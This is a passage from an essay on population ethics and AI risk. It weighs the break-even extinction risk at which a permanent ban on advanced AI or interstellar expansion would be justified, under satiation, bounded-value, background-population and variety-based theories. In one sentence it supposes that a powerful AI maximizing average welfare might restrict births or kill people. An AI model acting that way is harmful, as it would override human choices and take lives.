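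The curve also gives implausible results at low incomes. With γ = 2, someone who consumes $10,000 a year has a utility of 3, or 43% of the ceiling. If a ban froze that person's consumption, the break-even risk would be 57%, four times the figure for an average American. That is plausible, and Jones points out that poorer people have more reason to gamble on growth. But utility reaches zero at about $5,700 a year, which implies that anyone poorer would be better off dead. Billions of people live on less and plainly want to go on living. Because the curve fails at a seventh of American consumption, it is weak evidence about consumption a million times higher.

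These problems do not make satiation implausible. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, argues that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television and that people who already live well mainly need more years of life. The exact cutoffs are much less certain than the general pattern.

Satiation also means that people would hardly miss the consumption they give up to pay for safety. At a value of $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. Jones ran 10 million simulations with a baseline extinction risk between 0 and 2% and widely varying assumptions about how well spending reduces that risk. The best level of spending averaged 8% of GDP even when people cared only about themselves, although it was zero in a third of the simulations. Someone who accepts Jones's model should therefore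 compare a permanent ban with going ahead after heavy spending on safety, which could involve a much lower risk.

### Longer and better lives

The table's largest changes for γ = 2 and γ = 3 come from mortality. If AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, life expectancy in the model doubles from 100 to 200 years, and the cutoff for γ = 2 and 10% growth rises from 4.9% to 29%. Almost all of this increase comes from the extra years of life, because halving mortality with no extra growth would still give a cutoff of about 26%.

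Jones explains that mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". To the individual, dying of cancer and dying in an AI catastrophe are both deaths, so a large enough reduction in the risk of the first can compensate for an increase in the risk of the second. Extra consumption adds little for a person near the ceiling because utility levels off as consumption rises, whereas an extra year of life adds another year of near-maximal utility.

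Jones notes that his planner treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, and that many people would consider the risk of extinction much worse. They would accept less of that risk than the planner would in return for longer lives. Anyone who cares about the continuation of humanity, and not only about how long each person lives, has a reason to agree with them.

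The model also holds the ceiling on utility, ū, constant, though technology might raise it. Bostrom and colleagues expect superintelligence to make possible great improvements in health, subjective wellbeing and the richness of experience. Such changes could affect what people are able to enjoy, as well as what they can buy. If AI doubled ū from 7 to 14 and made consumption infinite, the total for γ = 2 would be 700 instead of 350, and the cutoff would be 54%, even with no change in mortality. The evidence for satiation comes from people with present-day minds and bodies, so it can't rule out a higher ceiling.

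A permanent ban would have to be judged over a very long future, so the effect of a lower discount rate matters. For γ = 2 and infinite consumption, Jones lowered the discount rate, excluding mortality, from 1% to −0.45%. The rate can be negative because it equals impatience minus the birth rate. If AI leaves mortality unchanged, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as the overall discount rate does. Even without AI, a society growing at 2% a year would spend almost all of a long future close to the ceiling, so it would lose almost nothing by forgoing AI.

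If AI halves mortality, the same change in the discount rate raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%. This is because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow half a percentage point faster every year. After 10,000 years, the population would be about 5 × 10^21 times as large as it would be without AI, a factor roughly equal to the number of stars in the affectable universe. A society confined to one star could not support such growth. The large cutoff therefore comes from unlimited population growth, even though each person's wants are easy to satisfy.

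### Extinction that comes later

Jones's main model assumes that AI either kills everyone immediately or never does. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) also considers AI that seems safe at first but destroys humanity later. It compares growth of 1.75% a year without AI to much faster growth after AI takes over the main economic decisions. The results below assume 30% annual growth with AI and a discount rate of 3% a year.

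| Curvature (equivalent to γ) | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk short of certainty | 20 years |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

With curvature of 1.5, which they consider realistic, society should accept AI only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. If extinction were certain but delayed, AI would be worth having only if people could enjoy it for at least 196 years first. They also model a danger that builds up as consumption grows. In the version where the annual risk of extinction levels off, society should accept a long-run risk of at most about 0.009% a year.

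These cutoffs are far lower than Jones's, mainly because Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a bare subsistence level of consumption. Their results fit a present standard of living about 47,000 times that level. With a curvature of 1.5, people would already be within half a percent of the utility ceiling, and a year of life would be worth more than 400 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's estimate. Adjusting utility to match Jones's figure, with everything else unchanged, raises the acceptable risk of immediate extinction from 0.28% to about 16%. Their warning about delayed extinction, however, doesn't depend on this calibration.

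The dates also depend on the discount rate. At 3% a year, an event 196 years from now counts for 0.28% of what it would count for today. On this calculation, certain extinction in 196 years is about as bad as a 0.28% risk of extinction now. Few people who worry about humanity's long-term future would accept that comparison. At a discount rate of 0.2%, the earliest acceptable date moves to more than 3,500 years from now. Growiec and Prettner conclude that, without discounting, a future that ends at any date is worse than one that continues forever.

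They are cautious about applying such models to extinction. The curvature in their formula comes from how individuals spread consumption over their lives, and nobody knows whether the same number should apply to the risks that humanity takes as a whole. They add that the decision may fall to a few political leaders or company heads who are unusually willing to gamble. In that case, a permanent ban might never happen even if most people would choose one.

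### More resources can support more people

A person's satisfaction levels off as their resources grow, but a civilization can also use resources to create more people. Jones gives a simple formula for a society in which N people are born each year, live for LE years and enjoy utility u(c) throughout. If the society faces an extinction risk of δ and does not discount the future, its expected welfare is

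W = (1 − δ) × N × LE × u(c)

Jones uses this formula to show that doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of up to 50%. Doubling N has the same effect on W as doubling LE, so a technology that let a society support a thousand times as many people at the same standard of living would justify a risk of up to 99.9%. Jones does not reach this result because he compares futures with the same number of births, or the same birth rate.

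The difference is easy to see with his utility function for γ = 2. Suppose one star supports ten billion people who each consume ten times as much as an average American today. They could expand to 1,000 stars and either share the new resources among themselves or add people at the same standard of living:

Same people: s = (10^10 × 6.9) / (10^10 × 6.9999) = 0.986, so p* = 1.4%

More people: s = (10^10 × 6.9) / (10^13 × 6.9) = 0.001, so p* = 99.9%

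Individuals are equally satiable in both cases. On the total view, a society with 1,000 stars would choose the second use because it produces about a thousand times as much value.

In fact, the total view makes the best attainable value exactly proportional to resources, however quickly each person's wants level off. With resources R, a society can support R/c people who each consume c, so its total value is

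(R/c) × u(c) = R × u(c)/c

The best level of consumption per person, c, is the one that maximizes u(c)/c, and it does not depend on total resources, R. With γ = 2 it is c = 2/7, or about $11,400 a year, which gives each person half the maximum utility. A society that gains resources should therefore add people and keep consumption per person the same. Faster satiation strengthens the case for this, because it makes extra consumption per person a worse use of resources relative to adding people.

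Growiec and Prettner allow society to maximize total welfare, average welfare, or something in between, by weighting welfare by population size raised to a power between 0 and 1. But their calculations assume that population grows at the same rate with and without AI, so population growth only changes the effective discount rate. That assumption leaves out the benefit of a larger population, which a civilization loses if a ban keeps it from reaching other stars.

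harsimony let AI change population growth in Jones's model. In the version with infinite consumption and halved mortality, γ = 2 gives a cutoff of about 30%. It rises to 52% if AI instead raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year. harsimony disliked this result, because fast enough population growth would justify almost any risk, and tried making the value of population level off too. Counting the logarithm of population reduced the cutoff to 36%. A curve with a ceiling reduced it to 8%, however fast the population grew.

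As those last figures show, the claim that a person needs little is not enough to rescue the argument, because it concerns only u(c), the value a person gets from consumption, and not N, the number of people. A defender of restraint must also hold that extra people add less and less value, or none. The first option requires a ceiling on the value of whole populations, and evidence about individual consumption cannot establish one.

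### If adding people has no value

The second option is to deny that creating happy people makes the world better. Many people find this natural. They want everyone to have a good life, but don't think it's regrettable if nobody lives around a particular star. The number of people can then stay fixed in the comparison, and the satiable-wants calculation applies directly. In the example above, s is 0.986 instead of 0.001.

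The average view gives the same result if a civilization's value depends on the average welfare of the people alive at each time. A small, rich civilization could then be almost as good as one that fills the galaxy, if it lasts as long. But on the average view, as described earlier, whether to create someone can depend on the welfare of unrelated people far away. Growiec and Prettner mention that a powerful AI that maximized average welfare might restrict births, or even kill people, to keep the population small.

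A person-affecting view avoids these problems, but it also removes most of the reason for preserving a restrained civilization over the very long term. Nearly everyone who would live in such a civilization over the next billion years doesn't exist yet. This view doesn't count preventing their births as a loss, so the loss from extinction is mainly the remaining lives of people alive today. A defender of restraint cannot count the future generations that a ban would save on Earth while ignoring the people who might live around other stars.

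With those generations left out, the length of existing people's lives becomes the main issue. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. He supposes that successful superintelligence could keep everyone's mortality at that of a healthy 20-year-old today, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a permanent ban would prevent this, s = 40/1,400, or about 0.03, and going ahead raises life expectancy at any risk below 97%. Even a gain of 20 years would give a cutoff of 33%.

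Years of life may have diminishing returns too. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, even with a modest bonus for winning. He models this with a curvature of 0.26, a value from health economics. If the value of a lifespan therefore rises with the 0.74th power of its length, 40 years are worth about 7% as much as 1,400, and the cutoff is still 93%. The cutoff would fall to 50% only if the curvature were about 0.8. People's desire for more years would have to level off much faster than these estimates suggest before a ban on life extension seemed a small loss.

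Waiting can be better than haste even when the cutoff is high. When Bostrom allows safety research to reduce the risk over time, the best choice in his models is often to wait, usually for no more than a few years. Never going ahead is best only when the initial risk is extremely high and safety hardly improves. The people in these models also don't need distant stars, because a society around the Sun could support ten billion people for 1,400 years each. On a person-affecting view, people alive today might lose almost nothing from a ban on interstellar probes, while a ban on the technology needed to stop ageing could deprive them of most of the life they might have had.

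## The view that a civilization's value has a low ceiling

Someone who thinks that extra happy people make the world better can still defend permanent restraint if there is a limit to how much value extra people can add. The limit would have to be low enough for a society around one star to come close to it. The other 10^22 stars would then add little, however many people might have lived around them.

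*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives a simple theory of this kind, bounded total utilitarianism. In this theory, value equals f(T), where T is the total wellbeing of everyone who ever exists, and f always rises with T but never passes some upper limit. The ceiling is low if f flattens out at a total that the solar system could support. Pleasant but permanent stagnation, which Bostrom would class as an existential catastrophe, would then be close to the best achievable outcome.

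### What a ban would leave of common-sense utopia

The standard example of such a society is common-sense utopia. As MacAskill and Moorhouse describe it, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to live on Earth or beyond it. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and can join a wide range of groups and cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, nature on Earth has recovered, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little. Science and technology keep advancing without endangering the world.

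A restrained civilization could have much of this. Peace, tolerance and cultural variety depend more on institutions than on nanotechnology or superintelligence. Energy would not be an obstacle either, because a hundred billion people each using ten times today's average power would need only 1 or 2% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Housing and feeding them while most of the planet returned to wilderness would be harder, so a ban that kept everyone on Earth might mean a smaller society.

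How healthy people could be depends on what the ban covers. Without advanced biotechnology, they might never be free of ageing, chronic pain or severe depression. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one such problem can leave an otherwise excellent life closer to the median than to the best of today's lives. A recovered wilderness would also be full of wild animals, and it is hard to see how anyone could minimize their suffering without powerful biotechnology.

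A permanent ban would also threaten personal freedom, because it needs an enforcer. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a world in which small terrorist groups could kill everyone with engineered pathogens. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian control would make civilization 5% less valuable at all future times. Expected value is then 0.95 with the government and 0.99 without it, so the government would do more harm than good. The same loss would weaken the case for a technology ban. If common-sense utopia had a retained share of 0.9, a 5% loss from enforcement would lower it to 0.855 and raise the break-even risk from 10% to 14.5%.

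The low-ceiling view gives much more support to a ban on expansion than to a ban on most advanced technology. A world that outlawed only self-replicating spacecraft could go on learning and curing diseases for millions of years, while one that blocked all further technological change would have to stop at the standard of life it had already reached.

### Reasons to believe in a low ceiling

The main reason for this view is that common-sense utopia already seems about as good as anyone could ask for. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the outlook behind this judgement "easygoing liberalism". On this outlook, what matters is that people can live the lives they want, and abundance and freedom are basically enough for that. When they examine low ceilings, they place common-sense utopia at least halfway to the ceiling. They think a much higher ceiling would no longer fit the intuition that makes people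 want a ceiling.

Judgements about gambles also support this view, but less strongly than they may appear to. *Beyond Existential Risk* reports the intuition that no future could be good enough to justify giving up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. Refusing this gamble shows only that s is above 0.001. A person with s = 0.01 would also refuse it, yet would accept a 98% risk of extinction for a 2% chance of the best feasible future. Someone who puts s above 0.5 must also refuse a gamble with even chances of the best feasible future and extinction, which is a much less obvious judgement.

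MacAskill and Moorhouse give two reasons to distrust the intuition. People are often insensitive to scale, even when they decide how much to give to charity. They also tend to think one attainable improvement would make life nearly perfect, then raise their expectations once they have it. The inhabitants of common-sense utopia might similarly come to see it as a modest beginning.

The second point is about how good life could become, whereas a ban on expansion mainly limits how many people there are. Someone could accept that individual lives might be far better than we imagine and still doubt that a thousand copies of an excellent society are a thousand times as good as one. Insensitivity to scale could explain that doubt, but defenders of the linear view cannot assume that the doubt is an error, because the linear view is what is in dispute.

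A ceiling also prevents fanaticism, because for any sacrifice there is some probability of winning so low that no prize, however large, would justify it. For example, if common-sense utopia is 80% of the way to the ceiling, no prize could justify more than a 20% risk of losing it.

A more theoretical argument comes from gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize has a value of 2 if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, because the probability halves each time the value doubles, so the total is infinite. The game is therefore better than any prize it could give, and a player who had just won would always want to return the prize and play again.

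The game also violates continuity, one of the axioms behind the formula p* = 1 − s. Continuity implies that a small enough chance of playing the game, with extinction otherwise, is worse than a guaranteed good society. But any nonzero chance of playing it has infinite expected value. If value has no upper limit, we can always construct such a game by choosing a good enough future for each toss. Expected utility theory therefore requires a ceiling on value if it covers gambles like this. A similar game with ever worse outcomes would also require a floor, which many people find much harder to accept.

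This argument doesn't favour a low ceiling over a high one. Value could rise in proportion to resources until a civilization used every star in the affectable universe, and level off only far beyond that point. A ceiling that high would avoid the paradox, but s for common-sense utopia would still be 10^−22. The case for a low ceiling therefore rests almost entirely on intuitions about the society itself and about ordinary gambles with it.

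### A ceiling on the value of the whole universe

Bounded total utilitarianism adds up everyone's wellbeing, including that of any aliens. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the observable universe is tiny compared with the whole, which may be infinite, so a vast number of other civilizations probably exist. Our civilization could then make only a small difference to the total. Because a smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough stretch, they conclude that value would in practice be linear in our resources even if the value of the universe had a ceiling.

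The formula T/(T + k) illustrates the effect. Let T be the total wellbeing in the universe, with one common-sense utopia as the unit, and set k to 1, so that a single common-sense utopia in an otherwise empty universe is halfway to the ceiling. Our civilization adds nothing if it dies out, 1 if it accepts a ban and 10^22 if it fills every star it can reach. If other civilizations contribute B, the retained share is

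s = [V(B + 1) − V(B)] / [V(B + 10^22) − V(B)]

| Value elsewhere (B) | Retained share (s) | Break-even risk (p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 98 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 1 million | 10^−6 | 99.9999% |
| 10^22 | 2 × 10^−22 | practically 100% |

With 98 common-sense utopias elsewhere, the universe is about 99% of the way to its ceiling without us. One more would close a hundredth of the remaining gap, while filling every reachable star would close nearly all of it. The low ceiling therefore stops helping the restrained civilization long before the curve becomes almost straight over our possible contribution, which happens only when B is much larger than 10^22.

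The table also shows how a universe-wide ceiling can violate separability. If astronomers learned that 98 excellent societies had once existed in galaxies we can never reach, the highest risk worth running here would rise from 50% to 99%.

These results depend on the shape of the curve. The exponential curve described earlier, 1 − e^(−T/k), gives s = 0.63 for k = 1 whatever B is. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1, as its example of a bounded function. That curve gives s = 0.76 in an empty universe, rising to 0.86 in a crowded one. A stretch of curve is nearly straight only if it is short compared with the distance over which the curve bends. That distance grows with the total on T/(T + k), but not on the other two curves. A universe-wide ceiling can therefore favour restraint even in a crowded universe. Anyone defending restraint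 on this basis would need a reason to choose one of these two curves over others that look much the same at small totals, and the exponential curve conflicts with the dominance theorem discussed earlier.

When we are unsure whether aliens exist, even a small chance that we are alone can determine the retained share. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the universe is otherwise empty and a 99% chance that B is 10^22. On the T/(T + k) curve, a restrained civilization adds 0.5 in the empty universe and an expanding one adds 1, while both add almost nothing in the crowded universe. Their expected gains are 0.005 and 0.01, so the retained share is 0.5, the same as if we were certain to be alone.

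The possibility of an empty universe, though unlikely, matters more than that of a crowded one because our civilization could noticeably change how good the universe is only if the universe is otherwise empty. The crowded universe would matter more only if the empty one had a probability below about one in 10^22, and few people could claim to be that certain that aliens exist.

### The many-worlds version

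The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics might seem to supply the missing certainty. Under it, every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, so the branches together would contain an immense number of happy people, whatever happens in ours. If value rises smoothly with that number, it should rise in almost a straight line over the small range we can affect. Someone could avoid this conclusion by caring about the number of happy people in each universe separately, but this can seem as arbitrary as caring about the number per acre.

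The interpretation could settle the question only for someone extraordinarily confident in it, for the same reason as before. The argument also assumes that our gamble is independent of what happens in other branches. That is reasonable for a risk such as a laboratory accident, which might happen in only some branches, but less reasonable if the danger comes from a basic fact about the technology. If nobody can make a certain kind of machine safe, every civilization that builds one will die, in every branch. Civilizations that reason as we do may also make the same choice we make. If we should think of ourselves as deciding for all of them, the stakes are no longer a small part of the total, and returns may diminish a great deal over a range that large.

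### Theories that give less weight to numbers

A large background population has a similar effect on theories that put no ceiling on total wellbeing but give less weight to numbers in other ways. Tarsney and Thomas (2020) proved this for several such theories in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*. Their background population is everyone whose existence doesn't depend on our choices, such as past animals and distant aliens.

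Average utilitarianism is the simplest case. Suppose the background contains Z individuals with average wellbeing c, and a choice adds n people with average wellbeing a. The overall average rises by

n(a − c) / (n + Z)

When Z is far larger than n, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the ranking depends on n(a − c). Ranking options this way is critical-level utilitarianism, with the critical level set at c, the average wellbeing of the background.

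Tarsney and Thomas prove the same result for variable-value views, on which each extra life adds less than the one before and the benefit of greater numbers has a limit. Several egalitarian theories converge with prioritarianism. But one theory, which gives each person a constant fraction of the weight of the next worse-off person, never converges with an additive theory. It implies that adding any number of excellent lives makes things worse if the background population already contains enough slightly better lives.

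The theorems assume that the average wellbeing of the background population is fixed, or the whole distribution of wellbeing in the egalitarian cases. How large the background must be for agreement depends on the options. The theorems also apply only to outcomes that are certain. Tarsney and Thomas leave open how these theories should handle risk, so the theorems alone do not yield a break-even probability.

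Tarsney and Thomas show how the size of the background population affects the importance of a large future. They count any near-term event that drastically reduces the future population as an existential catastrophe, which could include surviving on Earth for a very long time without settling the stars. In their example, 10^10 people are alive now and 10^17 more could live later, with an average wellbeing of 2. They compare the value of securing that future with that of raising the present generation's wellbeing from 1 to 1.5, and assume that the background population has an average wellbeing of 0.

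| Background population | Value of securing the future, relative to helping the present generation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2 times |
| 10^13 | About 4,000 times |
| 10^20 | About 40 million times |

Critical-level utilitarianism also gives 40 million. Average utilitarianism therefore agrees closely with it only when the background population is larger than the potential future population. But even a much smaller background population makes the future extremely important.

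The effect on the case for a permanent ban depends on how large the background population is relative to the restrained civilization's own. Suppose that 10^17 people will live under a ban and 10^39 will live without one, all equally happy, and that the only goal is to maximize expected average wellbeing. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that all the mammals of the past 66 million years amount to about 2.3 × 10^13 human lives, if each is weighted by its lifespan and number of cortical neurons. With that background, s is 0.9998 and the break-even risk is 0.02%. They also estimate that about 5 × 10^20 vertebrates have lived in the past 500 million years. If each of those counts as much as a human, s falls to 0.0002 and the break-even risk rises to 99.98%, so on this view the case for a ban could depend on how much moral weight a fish has.

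Background populations also allow manipulation. Tarsney and Thomas imagine average utilitarians in the Milky Way and total utilitarians in the Andromeda Galaxy. The Andromedans could breed quintillions of tiny animals with bland lives and send proof. The average wellbeing of the background population would then be close to zero, and the average utilitarians in the Milky Way would start to act almost like total utilitarians.

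One way to avoid all this is to ignore everyone whom present choices cannot affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that two people who follow this rule can work against each other even when they share the same values and information. Suppose an average utilitarian must create either a person with wellbeing 0, who will die before a second average utilitarian makes a choice, or a person with wellbeing −1, who will live past that choice. The second agent will then create either three people at 5 or one person at 6.

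If the person at 0 has already lived and died, the second agent ignores that life and creates one person at 6. If the person at −1 is still to come, the second agent counts that life and creates three people at 5, because the average is then 3.5 instead of 2.5. The first agent counts both generations, so it creates the person at −1, which leads to an average of 3.5, rather than the person at 0, which leads to an average of 3. Both agents would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three people at 5 to this outcome.

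### A ceiling on what our civilization adds

A defender of restraint can exclude the background more directly by applying the ceiling only to what our civilization adds to the universe. On this difference-making view, common-sense utopia can be halfway to the ceiling no matter how many aliens exist, and s stays at 0.5. However, the view no longer always favours the option with better prospects for the universe.

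The following example adapts one from *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022). There is an even chance that a rival civilization exists in a distant part of the universe and contributes 10 units of value. Under a ban, our civilization adds 10 units whether or not the rival exists. Going ahead leads to a war that destroys us if the rival exists, but lets us add 1,020 units if it doesn't. The table gives the total value of the universe.

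| Choice | Rival exists | No rival |
|---|---|---|
| Our civilization dies out | 10 | 0 |
| Ban | 20 | 10 |
| Going ahead | 10 | 1,020 |

Suppose that adding d units is worth d/(d + 10), which has a ceiling of 1. The ban adds 10 units, so it is worth 0.5. Going ahead has an even chance of adding nothing or 1,020 units, so it is worth half of 0.99, or 0.495, and the difference-making view favours the ban. A larger gain would not change this, because even a half chance of reaching the ceiling is worth only 0.5.

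Yet going ahead gives the universe better prospects. Both choices guarantee a total value of at least 10 and give a 50% chance of at least 20, but only going ahead gives any chance of more than 20. Going ahead therefore stochastically dominates the ban, meaning that it is at least as likely to reach every level of total value and more likely to reach some.

A hypothetical third option leads to a total of 10 if the rival exists and 20 if it doesn't. This option and the ban both give an even chance of 10 or 20, so someone who cares only about how good the universe is should be indifferent between them. Going ahead is better than the third option because it raises the 20 to 1,020 and leaves the 10 unchanged. That person should therefore prefer going ahead to the ban.

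Stochastic dominance is a modest requirement, compatible with a strong aversion to risk in the total value of the universe. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) proposes it as a general decision theory that avoids most of the problems of maximizing expected value. So a person who rejects maximizing expected value because it leads to fanaticism can't reject stochastic dominance for the same reason.

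Difference-making views can also lead several agents to an outcome that is certain to be worse. Greaves and colleagues show this with two donors, but it could also happen to two civilizations that never meet. Suppose a ban would let each civilization add 10 units. If both go ahead instead, exactly one will survive and add 1,020, but neither knows which. Each values the ban at 0.5 and going ahead at 0.495, so both choose the ban and together add 20 units instead of a certain 1,020.

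### How defenders can reply

The best reply is that stochastic dominance compares outcomes that occur in different states of the world. In the example, if the rival exists, the ban leads to a better universe, with 20 units rather than 10, so nobody who chose it could be sure of having made things worse. St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, observes that an option is worse in this stronger sense only if it is at least as bad in every state and worse in at least one. Standard difference-making views never prefer such an option when a single agent is choosing. Someone who cares about what our civilization contributes has a reason to care which outcomes go with which states, because the same total can reflect a large contribution by us or none at all.

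This reply makes the view coherent, but it means that the view is not concerned only with how good the universe is. Greaves and colleagues argue that such preferences cannot come from pure benevolence, though they do not claim that the preferences are always immoral. They suggest that a desire for a meaningful life may explain them. A similar desire on behalf of humanity would be understandable, but it is a weaker basis for a ban if the people who would have lived around other stars count as much as anyone else. The reply also does not address the problem that two civilizations that both choose a ban are certain to end up with less between them.

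St Jules also offers a repair, which is to order each option's possible outcomes from worst to best and then compare the options worst with worst and best with best. In the example, extinction gives totals of 0 and 10, the ban gives 10 and 20, and going ahead gives 10 and 1,020. Compared with extinction, the ban now adds 10 in both cases, for a value of 0.5, while going ahead adds 10 or 1,010, for an average value of about 0.75. Going ahead is now better, as stochastic dominance requires. But the comparison once again depends on people our choices do not affect, which the difference-making view was meant to avoid. St Jules acknowledges this, and adds that the repair gives up some of the original appeal of focusing on the difference we make.

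A bolder response is to reject the totals in the table. Perhaps each civilization's value has its own ceiling, and the value of the universe is the sum of these limited amounts. The 1,020 units would then be worth 0.99, and 10 units from either civilization would be worth 0.5. On this scale, the ban leads to a total of 1 or 0.5, while going ahead leads to 0.5 or 0.99. The ban has the better prospects, so preferring it is consistent with stochastic dominance.

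This version depends on what counts as one civilization. If settlers around a distant star founded a new civilization, it would have its own ceiling. Filling 10^22 stars with independent societies would then be worth about 10^22 times as much as having a single society at home, so value would again be proportional to resources. To avoid this, a defender of restraint must put all of humanity's descendants under one ceiling, even if they live in different galaxies and never communicate, while giving every alien civilization a separate ceiling.

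## The view that value depends on variety

A ceiling on value could apply to each kind of life or experience, whoever has it and wherever they live, rather than to a civilization. The first few lives of one kind would then add a great deal of value, and further near-copies would add less and less. In Forethought's draft *The Saturation View* (April 2026), MacAskill proposed a theory of this sort, which grew out of work with Christian Tarsney. The draft offers a new reason for diminishing returns, which is that a large enough civilization runs short of new kinds of good experience to create.

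### Why copies might be worth less

MacAskill compares two worlds with the same huge population. In Variety, everyone has a very good life, but people differ enormously in their bodies, personalities, interests and achievements, and the best lives are only modestly better than the worst. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety, with the same life history. He thinks Variety is better.

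Nearly all theories of population ethics imply the opposite. Suppose everyone in Variety rises to the level of the best-off person. Some people gain and nobody loses, so this is an improvement. The improved world has the same number of people at each level of wellbeing as Homogeneity. If only those levels matter, the two are equally good, and Homogeneity must be better than Variety. For a civilization that could copy digital minds, the best future would then be a monoculture, with as many copies as possible of the mind that produces the most wellbeing per unit of resources.

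MacAskill gives four arguments that variety matters in itself. One appeals to intuition. A moment of love or insight could be more wonderful than anything anyone has yet felt, yet never happen because the whole universe instead repeats another moment that is very slightly better. Leaving out the first moment seems a great loss.

Another argument starts from choices within a single life. Most people offered an extremely long life would choose many wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the best one, even if they were guaranteed never to be bored. Some utilitarians hold that an impartial observer should judge a world as if living through every life in it, and such an observer would presumably want variety across lives too. MacAskill also points to goods that seem special because they are new, such as Michelangelo's *David* compared with its replicas, or the first journey to the South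 Pole compared with the thousandth. Finally, he argues that valuing variety helps solve other problems in population ethics, including the repugnant conclusion and fanaticism.

One doubt about the first two arguments is that people may be counting variety twice. Paolo Lammens, commenting on the forum version of MacAskill's *The Saturation View* (2026), suspects that they imagine life in Homogeneity would be dull, although the example stipulates that everyone there is at least as well off as anyone in Variety. Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people's lives worse and nobody's better. In a later response to critics, MacAskill accepts this but says that the claim that Variety is better concerns the pattern of value in the world. He adds that a rule against such claims would also exclude any intrinsic value in art, knowledge or nature. This reply will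 satisfy only people who already think one outcome can be better than another without being better for anyone.

Variety could also matter only as a means of finding out what is worth wanting. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* argues that people discover this by trying different ways of living, so a theorist cannot work out the best future in advance. If that were the only reason to want variety, the millionth copy of a good life could be worth as much as the first, and variety would not support a ceiling.

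### How the theory adds up value

The Saturation View calculates the value of a world in five steps.

1. Every experience belongs to a type. Its type depends on qualities such as joy or awe, its complexity and what it is about, but not on how much welfare it contains.
2. The types form a landscape in which similar types lie close together.
3. Each good experience adds intensity to its own type, in proportion to its welfare, and may add some to similar types nearby. It adds nothing beyond a limited distance.
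4. A function φ converts the total intensity at each point into a level between 0 and 1, which MacAskill calls illumination. Each extra unit of intensity adds less than the one before, and the level approaches 1 without reaching it.
5. The value of the world is the sum of these levels across the landscape, with more weight on some types if they have more value to offer.

By default, bad experiences go through the same steps separately, and the theory subtracts their total. In symbols,

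V = Σ C(t) φ(I⁺(t)) − Σ C(t) φ(I⁻(t))

where I⁺(t) and I⁻(t) are the good and bad intensity at type t, and C(t) is the most value that type can contribute. (The full theory has a continuous landscape, so it uses an integral.) MacAskill assumes that the C(t) add up to a finite number, which is therefore the ceiling on value.

His toy model has nine types of experience in a three-by-three grid. The eight outer cells are for experiences with substantial welfare, and the central cell is for those that are barely good or barely bad. An experience in an outer cell spreads its welfare equally over that cell and all its neighbours, including diagonal ones. The function φ(x) = x/(x + 1) converts intensity into level, so an intensity of 1 gives a level of 0.5 and an intensity of 3 gives 0.75.

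A type in the middle of a side reaches six cells: its own, the two corners beside it, the centre, and the middle cells of the two adjoining sides. A corner type reaches only four. Each cell's level always stays below 1, so copies of a single life can never be worth more than 6, however many there are. A world with all eight outer types reaches all nine cells, so its value can approach 9.

| Total welfare | Copies of one life | Equal welfare in all eight outer types |
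|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 48 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 4,800 | 5.99 | 8.98 |

When there is little welfare in the world, variety hardly matters, and value grows almost in proportion to total welfare. MacAskill compares this approximation to Newtonian mechanics, which works well in ordinary conditions but fails in extreme ones. On his view, a copy of a life always adds some value, and a second identical life normally adds almost as much as the first.

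The theory avoids the repugnant conclusion because lives that are barely worth living reach only the central cell. Any number of them is therefore worth less than 1, while a varied population of excellent lives can be worth almost 9. Lammens calls this restriction ad hoc, because barely good lives might be just as varied as excellent ones. MacAskill mainly responds that the landscape is a way of organizing moral judgements, so it need only include variety worth having. He also argues that some experiences, such as creative insight, cannot be barely good.

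### What a planet-bound civilization could cover

The draft does not discuss bans on technology, but the toy model can be used to estimate how much value they might lose. In this model, a civilization loses less value if it gives up 99% of its welfare than if it gives up its variety. If a restrained civilization has 48 units of welfare spread over all eight outer types and an unrestrained one has 4,800, the restrained civilization's retained share is 7.4/8.98, or 0.83, so the break-even risk is 17%. If it instead had all 4,800 units but only one kind of life, its share would be 0.67 and the break-even risk 33%.

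The real landscape would have far more than nine cells. MacAskill suspects that coming arbitrarily close to the ceiling would take trillions of trillions (at least 10^24) of different forms of life or experience. This figure is an intuition rather than an estimate from evidence. For comparison, Bostrom's figure for human lives on Earth over the next billion years is 10^16.

If whole lives are the units of variety, Earth's 10^16 people could represent at most 10^16 of the 10^24 forms, even if every life were entirely different. A civilization that represented all the forms would be about a hundred million times as good, so s would be at most 10^−8 and the break-even risk would be at least 99.999999%.

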